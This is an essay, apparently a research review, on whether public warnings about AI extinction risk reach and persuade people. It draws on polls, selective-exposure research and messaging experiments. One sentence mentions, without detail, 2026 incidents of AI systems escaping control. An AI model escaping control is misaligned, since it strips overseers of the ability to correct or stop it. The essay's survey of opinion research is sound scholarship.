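In an audience made up only of people who feel they know a great deal about AI, 50% would be very concerned, compared with 38% of all adults. The Clearer Thinking survey found no link between self-rated knowledge and concern, but it had almost no participants at the very bottom of the knowledge scale, where Quinnipiac's figures for total concern drop. If audiences for AI warnings are mostly worried people, the main reason is probably an interest in AI's dangers rather than in AI in general.

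Americans who are older, have lower incomes or lack a four-year college degree are more likely to know hardly anything about AI. The share is 9% among people with a four-year degree and 25% among those without one. It is 10% among Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008), 24% among baby boomers and 50% among those born before 1946. Among people in households earning under $50,000 a year it is 24%, compared with 8% in households earning over $200,000. A long essay published online seems a poor way to reach them with a warning.

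People who know about AI may not have heard the warnings. A student who uses a chatbot for homework may rate her knowledge highly and never have come across the argument for extinction. An older YouGov poll is more informative because it asked about extinction directly. It surveyed 1,000 American citizens in April 2023, weeks after the open letter calling for a pause. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%.

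One explanation is that nearly everyone had heard about the danger of nuclear weapons, while in 2023 the warnings about AI had mostly reached people who were already interested in it. The poll can't confirm this, because people who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other threats, and using a chatbot might have worried people even if they hadn't heard campaigners' warnings.

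In the same poll, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Pew found in 2023, however, that older people were warier of AI in daily life. The gap in concern about extinction may have little to do with what each group had heard about AI, because younger adults were also more than twice as likely to be concerned about human extinction in general.

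### Who thinks of AI unprompted

The longest-running measure of awareness of the warnings comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which has tracked public awareness of AI extinction risk since 2022. Its surveys ask Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. The question doesn't mention AI. Respondents count as aware if they list AI, robots or computers, but not if they list only "technology".

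| Survey | Share listing AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The last figure comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and Otto published the one before it. Both surveys used about 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. With samples that small, the rise from 24% to 34% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the true rise could be as little as three points or as much as 17. The Observatory's suggestion that awareness is growing faster than before is much less certain, as it acknowledges, because awareness had already risen nine points over the previous interval of 20 months.

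The bigger difficulty is that people can hear warnings about AI and still not name it. In April 2023, 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI, while 46% of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity. The samples differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that YouGov asked about AI by name and the Observatory left people to think of it. More of YouGov's respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change than about AI. Somebody who ranked the threats in that order would have filled all three of the Observatory's places before getting to AI, however many warnings they had heard.

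So the Observatory's label of "aware" is narrower than having heard the warnings. Joan would count as unaware, because she has heard the argument and doesn't believe it. A man whose only source is *The Terminator* would count as aware if he wrote "robots". Zaller's theory also holds that people answer surveys from whatever considerations come most readily to mind, and that recent ones come first. After months of news about AI, some people who heard the warnings in 2023 may have thought of them more readily. The researchers add that some participants don't take every question seriously, and say they wouldn't put much weight on the 34% by itself.

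Google searches give a different sort of evidence, since people who look something up are at least curious about it. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025 and found low interest throughout. Searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. A smaller peak in August 2025 coincided with a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide", which followed news coverage of a 16-year-old's death in California. The researchers concluded that warnings about extinction hadn't caused the smaller peak.

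Search data can entirely miss people who hear a warning, because someone who watches a clear explanation on television has no need to look anything up. The data do offer evidence about the process Lazarsfeld's team described, in which a campaign rouses interest and interested people then look for more information. Until September 2025, there was little sign of warnings about extinction having this effect on any lasting scale.

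Trippenbach and colleagues also identified two groups that campaigners could most easily mobilise, which they called Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians. They estimated that the two groups include about 51 million people across five countries. Both groups follow the news closely, take more civic action than average, and already worry about AI's effects. Targeting them makes sense for a campaign that wants petitions signed, but because they are the easiest people to reach, such a campaign would provide little evidence about premise 2.

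### The news of 2026

The warnings of September 2026 spread through different channels. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 170 million views. That figure counts each time the post appeared on a screen, so one person scrolling past it twice adds two views. Many of the viewers were presumably people like Kath, who would have seen it anyway.

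Where the story spread next is better evidence that it reached new people. CNN, CBS and Fox News all interviewed Coxon. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram, the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction, and the podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of AI safety. People don't follow TMZ for AI policy, so they came across the subject by accident, as with the ten minutes at the village fête. The message was not new, but earlier warnings from people who had left AI companies had reached much smaller audiences. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions about powerful AI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril.

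Some pollsters that month asked people what they believed about the risk instead of whether they had heard the warnings. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported a Politico survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted between 13 and 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This result can't show how many had heard the warnings, since people like Derek would be in the 63% too.

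The Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times came closer to the right question, finding that 69% had followed the slowdown story. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 45% of adults felt that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI. Even if all of them followed the story, the other 24 points must have come from people who felt they knew less, which would be more than two in five of that group. The comparison is rough because the polls used different samples, and some people will have claimed to follow news that they had only glimpsed. Still, it is reasonable to think that the story reached many people with no particular interest in AI.

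The two polls don't show whether the story reached the people who know least. In March, 79% of adults felt they knew at least "some", and they could account for all of the 69% who had followed the story, so all of the 19% who knew hardly anything could have missed it. The Observatory's rise from 24% to 34% does suggest that some people were newly reached, but the Observatory attributes the rise to faster AI progress and the summer's heavily reported incidents of AI systems escaping control, and doesn't mention the September resignations. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by asking the same people Quinnipiac's question about knowledge and the Reuters/Ipsos question about the news, then asking those who had followed the story whether they had heard of the danger before.

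## Whether people with settled views seek out agreement

By 1950, Lazarsfeld's team and others had observed in field studies that people tend to hear messages they already agree with. The idea behind premise 4 became prominent in social psychology after Leon Festinger published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1957. Festinger argued that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with something they have done, and that they act to reduce it. Once people have committed to a view or a decision, they can do this by looking for information that supports it and avoiding information that doesn't. For example, it is easier for a smoker to skip an article about lung cancer than to give up smoking.

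Some early tests supported the idea. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes one from 1961 in which mothers said whether they thought genes or surroundings mattered more to a child's development, then chose between two speeches. They overwhelmingly picked the one that agreed with them.

However, Sears and Freedman (1967), in *Selective Exposure to Information*, found little evidence that people have a psychological preference for information they agree with. According to Soley (1981), in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, their earlier review had covered 14 published laboratory studies, of which three supported the idea. In the other 11, people showed no preference, gave ambiguous results or preferred information that contradicted them. Sears and Freedman attributed the agreement found in real audiences to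 de facto selectivity, in which factors such as education and religion affect what people are exposed to. They advised researchers to turn to other questions.

Soley thought the reviewers had confused the claim that people defend a decision they have just made in a laboratory with the claim that people favour attitudes they have long held. He found little support for the first claim and more for the second. In his own test, he measured what participants thought of various political figures and, two weeks later, left each participant in a room that was empty except for books attributed to those figures. Familiarity with the author predicted which book people picked up much better than agreement did. If that holds for AI, many people who buy a book about extinction may do so because they have heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

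### The pooled result

Hart and colleagues statistically combined the results of 91 studies, with just under 8,000 participants in total, and settled much of the argument about whether people prefer information that agrees with them. In a typical study, people reported a view, a decision or a habit, then chose from a list of articles, half of which supported it. The researchers counted how many supporting and opposing articles each person chose.

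On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views. The pooled difference between the two kinds of choice was about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.36), which Hart and colleagues translate into odds of 1.92 to 1. If each person had to choose one of two articles, about 66 in 100 would choose the one that agreed with them and 34 the one that opposed them. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people were willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

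A preference of this size is too weak to produce the audience in the imaginary town, where 20 worried residents and two dismissive ones went to a talk. Suppose the town held two talks on the same evening, one warning about AI and one dismissing the danger, and all 200 worried and all 200 dismissive residents had to attend one of them. With a 66 to 34 split, 132 worried residents and 68 dismissive ones would hear the warning, a ratio of about two to one rather than ten to one. Most of the imbalance would have to come from who attends a talk at all.

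People with this preference would also still see opposing views over time. Someone who picks the agreeing article 66% of the time has less than a 2% chance of picking it ten times in a row. This assumes that everyone has the same mild preference. The 66% could instead be an average of some people who always choose agreement and many who have no preference, and the first group would never read an opposing article.

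The samples were also unrepresentative, since 96% of the groups in the analysis were university or high school students. The effect was much larger in the groups that included other people, at 0.66, equivalent to a split of about 77 to 23. Hart and colleagues suggest that older people have more developed views and more practice at avoiding challenges to them. Only 13 groups included people who weren't students, so this is weak evidence that 0.36 is too low for the general public.

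### Commitment and confidence

If the claim about AI is right, people with firmer views should be more selective. Hart and colleagues tested this with two measures of firmness and got opposite results. The table covers only studies that compared different levels of commitment or confidence. Its percentages are the published effects, converted as above.

| Measure | Level | Effect (*d*) | Share choosing the agreeing article |
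|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Low | 0.15 | 57% |
| Commitment | Moderate | 0.24 | 61% |
| Commitment | High | 0.43 | 69% |
| Confidence | Low | 0.53 | 72% |
| Confidence | Moderate | 0.29 | 63% |
| Confidence | High | 0.19 | 59% |

Committed people were more selective, as the claim predicts, but confident people were less selective. Hart and colleagues had predicted both results. People who feel attached to a view have more to lose by finding out it is wrong, while people who feel sure they can answer a challenge have no need to avoid one.

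The result for confidence is the less certain of the two. It is clear if we assume that all the studies measured the same effect, but it falls just short of statistical significance if we allow the effect to vary from study to study, which seems more realistic. Earlier reviews had found no link between confidence and selectivity, and two studies by Brechan, one of Hart's co-authors, found that confident people were *more* selective. The review also used the word "confidence" loosely. Some studies asked people how sure they were, but others told people falsely that they were good at making decisions, or put them in a good mood.

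Commitment was also a mixed category. Researchers raised it by having people put time into a task, defend a view to an audience or think about their own death. Few of these resemble how someone comes to a firm view on AI. The closest is probably defending a view to an audience, as people do when they argue about AI online every week.

Still, the two measures should be treated separately. Joan, the well-read sceptic, is confident, but the meta-analysis gives no reason to think she avoids books that warn of extinction, and she has read one. Kath, who gives such books to her brothers, has put effort and some of her reputation into her view, and people like her are the most likely to stick to sources that agree with them. Walter is certain but has never had to defend his view. These studies don't show what he would choose, though he would most likely watch the football instead.

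Values mattered more than either measure. In studies that compared the two kinds of issue, the effect was 0.80 for issues tied to people's lasting values and 0.33 for other issues. People could therefore become more selective about what they read on AI if the subject becomes tied to religion, class or party. The preference for agreement vanished when the articles came from people with no expertise in the subject, such as a passer-by.

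People's choices also depended on what they needed the information for. When opposing information was more useful, as when preparing for a debate, they preferred it about as strongly as people usually prefer information that agrees with them (*d* = −0.39). A sceptic who expects to argue with a colleague about AI therefore has a good reason to read arguments that AI could cause human extinction.

The claim also implies that people without settled views won't be selective, and there is some support for this. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (2013) reports three experiments in which shoppers who were leaning towards a product, but hadn't yet chosen it, did not favour information that supported it. Choosing a product is very different from judging the risk of human extinction, but Derek the van driver, who leans towards worry without having decided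 anything, may be in a similar position.

### Enjoying agreement and trusting it

Festinger's explanation is that agreement feels good, or at least that disagreement feels bad. Economists have a second explanation, in which people care only about accuracy and choose sources that agree with them because they have reason to trust those sources. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) point out in *The Demand for News* that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour, so watching what people read won't distinguish between them.

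To illustrate the second explanation, suppose Joan thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger of extinction is small. She then reads two columnists for the first time. Ann says the danger is small, and Bill says it is large. Joan assumes that half of all columnists are experts, who get such questions right 90% of the time, and that the rest are guessers, who get them right half the time.

From Joan's perspective, an expert had an 82% chance of saying "small" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a guesser had a 50% chance. The probability that Ann is an expert is therefore 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50), or 62%. An expert had an 18% chance of saying "large", so the probability that Bill is an expert is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50), or 26%.

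A new AI incident is in the news, and Joan has time to read one column about it. Given her views, she can expect Ann to judge the incident correctly 75% of the time and Bill 61% of the time, so she should read Ann even if she takes no pleasure in being agreed with. Kath, who is 90% sure of the opposite view, should read Bill for the same reason. If Derek thought the odds were even, he would have no reason to prefer either columnist.

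Joan has acted reasonably, but her choice is only as good as the 90% she started with. If she is wrong about that, she has probably picked the guesser, who won't correct her.

Chopra and colleagues ran experiments to separate the two explanations. They recruited people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump and told them about an official report with two findings, one awkward for each party. In the first experiment, the report estimated that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The researchers told some participants that the *Boston Herald* had reported both findings, and told the rest that it had reported only the job losses. Both statements were true because the newspaper had run an article of each kind. The second experiment did the same with a Republican healthcare plan, but the one-sided article left out the finding that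 helped the Republicans. Everyone could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter of the newspaper's articles.

Voters were less likely to sign up when they heard that the paper had slanted its reporting against their side, but hearing that it had slanted their way did not make them more likely to. Among Trump voters, hearing that the paper had slanted to the left cut sign-ups by 5.2 percentage points from 19.1%, while hearing that it had slanted to the right left them almost unchanged. Among Biden voters, a slant to the right cut sign-ups by 8.6 points from 18.1%, and a slant to the left cut them by 2.6 points, which could be chance. These results don't fit a concern for accuracy alone, which should put people off any slant, or for agreement alone, which should make them keener on a paper that slants their way.

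So people penalized a slant against their side but largely tolerated a slant towards it. Chopra and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that the wish for accuracy and the wish for agreement mattered about equally. People rarely admitted to wanting agreement. When asked to explain their decision, those who had heard about one-sided reporting mentioned accuracy less often and gave vaguer reasons.

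The finding comes from party politics, where people identify with a side. Over four in five participants didn't want the newsletter, whatever they had heard about it. People who don't identify with a side on AI risk may respond differently.

*Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?* (2020) puts more weight on trust. Participants viewed a news source that agreed with them, challenged them or was balanced, and the researchers measured how uncomfortable they felt and how credible they found it. Discomfort was low in all cases, but participants rated agreeing and neutral sources as more credible than challenging ones. However, people might rate a source as less credible because they already dislike its argument, so low credibility may not be their real reason for rejecting it.

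A third possibility is that people mistakenly pick sources that agree with them. Suppose a reader expects a particular answer to each of 100 yes-or-no questions and will turn out to be right on 80 of them. She can consult one of two slanted newspapers.

- **Papers that sometimes print falsehoods.** The agreeing paper always prints the answer she expects when it is true, and half the time when it is false. When it contradicts her, it must be right, because it would never lie in that direction. Following it gives her 90 correct answers. The opposing paper contradicts her on all 20 questions that she has wrong and on 40 that she has right, so she does best to ignore it and stay at 80.
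- **Papers that only leave things out.** The agreeing paper prints proof when it has proof for her side and is otherwise silent, which never changes her answer, so she stays at 80. The opposing paper prints proof for the other side in half of the 20 cases that she has wrong, which takes her to 90.

A reader who wants the truth should therefore choose the agreeing paper in the first case and the opposing one in the second. In *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) tested this kind of choice in an experiment, using abstract questions on which participants had no side to defend. Participants often chose the less useful source. The most common mistake was to choose the source that leaned towards what they already expected, and a smaller group made the opposite mistake. Charness and colleagues report that participants chose this way on purpose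 and thought it sensible, which suggests that they reasoned wrongly about which source would tell them more.

Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found a different rule of thumb in a similar experiment. People tended to consult the more reliable of two sources, even when the other would have been more informative.

Why sceptics avoid warnings matters to anyone trying to reach them. A better messenger won't help much if they avoid warnings because disagreement is unpleasant. But if they doubt the source, they might well listen to someone they already trust, and in 2026 a former employee of an AI company might do better than a campaign group. On Chopra and colleagues' estimate, a trusted messenger would solve about half the problem.

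People seem to welcome even bad news when it matches what they expect. In *Biases in Information Selection and Processing*, people who were more pessimistic about the Covid-19 pandemic were substantially more likely to prefer articles with pessimistic headlines. When the researchers gave people an article at random, those who got the one they hadn't preferred rated it as less reliable. If much of the public is firmly uneasy about AI, as the polling suggests, then warnings about AI match what they already think, and a preference for agreement would help the campaigners.

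### What people read when nobody is testing them

In laboratory studies, people choose between two articles on a subject the researchers picked. Records of what people choose outside the laboratory, where they aren't limited in this way, show a weaker tendency to seek out agreement.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, estimated the political make-up of the audiences of American news websites. The average conservative visited sites whose audience was about 61% conservative, while the average liberal visited sites whose audience was about 53% conservative. The gap was 7.5 points, compared with 100 under complete separation.

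In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) examined records of the websites that individual Americans visited in 2015 and 2016. He found that most people in both parties had fairly moderate news diets and did much of their reading on large mainstream sites. The diets of Democrats and Republicans overlapped by about 65% in 2015 and about 50% in 2016. But a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites. This would be expected if the average preference for agreement comes mostly from a committed few, though the study didn't test that.

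Researchers mostly classify browsing records by site, but two people who read the same site may click on different stories. Nearly every outlet covers AI, so we can't tell which AI articles Joan and Kath open just from knowing that they read the same newspaper.

Social media seems to be more one-sided. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that about half of what the median American user saw in 2020 came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. About 15% came from the other side, and the rest was in between. People only partly choose what they see there, because it depends on their friends, family and Facebook's ranking system as well as their own tastes.

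The researchers then ran an experiment with more than 23,000 consenting users around the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook showed a randomly chosen group about a third less content from like-minded sources. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not measurably change on any of eight measures, including how extreme their views were and how much they disliked the other party. They also reacted to a larger share of the posts they still saw from like-minded sources.

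That result is awkward for both sides of the argument about premise 4. People did seem to want some agreement and to seize on it when they saw less of it. But seeing less of it for three months had no detectable effect on their opinions, so a settled view evidently doesn't need constant agreement. A few months of posts may have been too little to change the views of people who had spent years forming their politics.

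### Subjects people care less about

Most of these studies concern party politics. For most people, AI risk is probably more like the topics in *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, an eye-tracking experiment by Tian, Zhou and colleagues. They gave Chinese students mock social media feeds on questions such as whether young people should hide their posts from their parents, or whether a couple should come from similar families. Each feed had ten posts. Some feeds had eight posts that agreed with the student and two that disagreed, some had the reverse, and some were evenly split. The analysis covered 99 students.

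The students skimmed agreeing and opposing posts equally, but they opened a larger share of whichever kind was rarer in the feed. When most posts agreed with them, they opened 56% of the opposing posts and 44% of the agreeing ones. When most posts disagreed with them, they opened 62% of the agreeing posts and 40% of the opposing ones. When the feed was evenly split, there was no difference. When the feed also offered longer articles, students were more likely to open neutral ones (35%) than ones that took a side (28%).

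Tian and colleagues suggest that the Confucian ideal of the golden mean, which values moderation, led students to balance their reading. This is a guess, because they had no comparison group from another culture and didn't measure the students' motives. A simpler explanation would be that people who have read four posts making the same point want to know what the other two say. The feeds were also short enough to read almost to the end, unlike real ones.

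If this carries over, a person with no great stake in AI who has seen a week of warnings may be quite curious about a rebuttal, and one who has seen a week of rebuttals may be just as curious about a warning. Warnings dominated the news in September 2026, so sceptical arguments would have been scarcer.

Nanotechnology offers a closer parallel to AI, since it was new, technical and unfamiliar when researchers studied it. *Stimulating Upstream Engagement* (Xenos and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what leads people to look for information about nanotechnology at an early stage of its development. *Selecting Our Own Science* (Yeo and colleagues, 2015) examines how people's traits and the setting of their search affect what they choose. Both treat the search for information as dependent on circumstances as well as opinions, which fits the finding that people preparing for a debate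 read the other side. But nanotechnology never became a leading news story as AI has, so even good evidence about it would be a rough guide to what people do now.

There is very little evidence on AI itself. No published experiment seems to have recorded people's views on AI and then let them choose between articles that warn about it and articles that play down the danger. The closest is *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI* (Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues, 2025), a six-week study that randomly assigned 132 Chinese undergraduates to learn about AI through a structured course, group discussions or their own research.

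The researchers measured how far each student's attitude to AI was from neutral. Attitudes became more extreme among students who did their own research and less extreme among students on the course. Selective exposure would explain this, since only the students doing their own research were free to pick sources they agreed with, but the study didn't record which sources they picked. They may have read widely and become more extreme because they learned more, or because nobody pointed out the weak arguments. With about 44 students in each group, the difference might also be smaller in a repeat of the study.

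Premise 4 therefore remains untested on AI risk. Evidence from other subjects suggests that people with settled views moderately prefer material they agree with, which is a much weaker claim than that they read nothing else.

### People who would have avoided the message

Even a mild preference for agreement matters if the people who skip a message are the ones it would have persuaded. Forced-exposure experiments can't show this, because they don't distinguish people who would have watched from people who would have changed the channel. Some political scientists have run experiments that let participants choose what to watch.

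Arceneaux and Johnson (2013), in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, assigned some participants to watch partisan American cable news and gave others a remote control and a choice of programmes that included entertainment. The partisan programmes had clear effects on people who had to watch them. The effects shrank when people could choose, largely because many of them watched something else. In some of the experiments, the researchers asked people what they would prefer to watch before assigning them a programme. They found that partisan news could move people who would rather have watched entertainment.

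People may not choose what they say they would choose. To account for this, De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, asked everyone for their preference and then split them at random. One half chose freely from sources that included partisan news from both sides, and the other half got whatever the researchers assigned. The researchers checked how often the first half's choices matched their stated preferences, and used this to work out how far wrong their estimates could be.

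They found that partisan media shifted the views of both its regular audience and people who would not otherwise have seen it. Opposing media could also bring the two camps closer together. On this evidence, a message can still persuade people who would normally avoid it, so premise 5, that people with settled views resist an opposing message when they meet one, looks too strong.

Later, less encouraging work by members of the same team compared people's stated news preferences with records of their web browsing. Stated preferences again suggested that opposing sources might persuade people. But people whose browsing records showed the most one-sided news diets changed their minds very little. Someone who says they like Fox News may be only a casual viewer, and casual viewers may be the ones who changed their minds.

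In *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla paid a randomly chosen group of regular viewers of Fox News, which leans to the right, $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week throughout September 2020. This was a strong test under everyday conditions, since the participants watched at home for a month and had chosen Fox News for years.

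The viewers who switched learned things that Fox had covered less, including facts about the pandemic. They changed their views on some current issues and thought less of Donald Trump and other Republicans, though they remained mostly conservative. People with settled views who had long chosen news they agreed with could still change their minds, at least on matters they had heard little about from the other side.

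Two months after the payments to watch CNN stopped, most of the effects on the Fox News viewers had gone. The viewers had changed their minds but not what they wanted to watch, so they went back to Fox News, which changed their minds back. This is discouraging for campaigners who hope to win over people who dismiss the risk from AI. A month of CNN cost up to about $420 a viewer, and no AI organisation could pay the public to keep watching.

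## How far AI risk messages move opinion on average

Messages about AI risk usually move people in the direction they argue for, but not very far, and the measured shift depends heavily on how researchers ask about people's views. Researchers have mostly tested messages that take about a few minutes, which is the most time that most people give a warning about AI. By contrast, the Fox News viewers who changed their minds had watched CNN for up to seven hours a week.

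### Headlines about extinction

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

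The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each saw five news headlines with the articles' opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, another's covered its present harms, and the third's covered its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

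The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved people's ratings, compared with the control group. A dash means the researchers didn't ask the question in that experiment.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | – | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale; +0.31 on a 1–10 scale |
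| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | – | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale; +0.14 on a 1–10 scale |
| Significance of present harms | – | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold to allow for this. Three results in the table pass it: the rises of 0.28 and 0.25 for existential harm, and the rise of 0.18 for present harms. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed the stricter threshold and did not appear when the researchers asked a larger sample the same question a few weeks later.

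A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is the same average change as 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step while the rest stay put. In every group, people still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that people need to appreciate both kinds of risk at once (*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

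The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make someone care less about biased algorithms. They are weaker evidence against the critics' wider complaint that such warnings draw news coverage, funding and regulators' attention away from present harms. A person can rate both dangers highly, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention.

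### One argument at a time

In 2024, AI Impacts asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again. This is closer to what a campaigner does in conversation. The study had four rounds with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main round.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this wide would still occur 6–7% of the time. Before the arguments, the average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so a few very high answers were pulling the average up. An average like that can shift when only a handful of people change their minds.

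The researchers also included a control argument, which claimed to show that AI might threaten humanity but only said that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, but third best in their ratings of how compelling the arguments were. One participant rated a real argument four out of five for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Some people were evidently rating the quality of the writing, being polite, or not reading closely.

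The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who chose from buttons showing ranges gave much lower initial estimates, and the researchers suspected that the "under 1%" and "1–5%" buttons made low answers seem reasonable.

In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of the risk, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates rose overall in later rounds, after the researchers removed the counterarguments. The sample was only 40 people, but a split of 21 to 7 would rarely happen by chance. Most tests of AI warnings show people only one side, whereas people outside a survey may also hear that the danger is a hoax.

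About 45 people saw each argument, so the ranking of the real arguments is unreliable. Still, the appeal to expert opinion did worst, although campaigners have relied on it since the open letters of 2023. One reader of the results plausibly suggested that it may have reassured people, because it cited expert estimates of the chance of extinction, such as 5%, and many participants had started with much higher estimates.

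Full articles have clearer effects. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reported an experiment from an Oxford master's dissertation that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read a frightening article on AI risk, one read an article that was hopeful about solutions, one read a mixture of the two, and the control group read no article. The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, or roughly 27 people and 6 if the groups were equal in size.

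All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it. The study used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could explain the differences. Johanna also acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

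### Asking people whether they have changed

The largest effects come from the weakest study designs. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed each of 350 Americans one of seven news items on AI risk, with 50 people per item, and asked the same questions before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

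Those rises are several times larger than the one AI Impacts measured. Longer and more professional material probably accounts for some of the gap, but the Observatory had no control group, so some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the news items. One of its measures is especially likely to overstate the effect. The Observatory repeated its question about the most likely causes of extinction after the item, and counted anyone who added AI or moved it up the list as more aware. Between about 30% and 52% did so, but naming AI required little more than remembering an article, read a few minutes earlier, on how AI could wipe out humanity.

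In a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts that took about three minutes to read. When asked whether the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risk from AI, 79% said it had made them more concerned. Wilson didn't ask how concerned they were beforehand and had no comparison group that read nothing.

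People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their level of concern. To answer accurately, readers would have to remember how concerned they were a few minutes earlier, and few would have had a definite level of concern to remember. It is easier for them to notice that they feel concerned now and credit the text. Someone like Kath might say "much more concerned" because the text reminded her of what she already believed. Friends and relatives might also want to give the answer Wilson hoped for.

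The answer options made the problem worse. Readers could say they were less concerned, just as concerned as before, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Because three of the five options were increases, someone clicking at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time.

Wilson's 79% and the 20% who raised their estimates for AI Impacts had fairly similar experiences, reading a short text about AI risk and answering straight away. The texts and questions differed, but much of the gap must come from asking people whether they had changed their minds instead of comparing their answers from before and after reading. Comparing answers is also imperfect, because some people repeat their first answer to look consistent. A randomly chosen control group avoids both problems, since nobody has to answer twice or describe their own change.

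### Beliefs move further than policy preferences

Some of the biggest effects in proper experiments come from messages that aren't about extinction. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI and the environment, or no text. One version said AI could cut energy use in buildings, and another said AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

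Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group averaged about +9. The positive text raised the rating by 21 points and the negative text lowered it by 29. When asked what the text had claimed, readers of the negative version gave an average answer below −70, but their own view averaged about −21. They had understood the message and partly accepted it, rather than merely repeating it.

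The negative text moved support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on the same 200-point scale. It also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 11 points, although it contained nothing about humanity in general. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

Reading any of the texts lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge of the subject by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. They seem to have realized from a little information how much they didn't know. This is another reason to ask people how familiar they are with the subject before they read the message.

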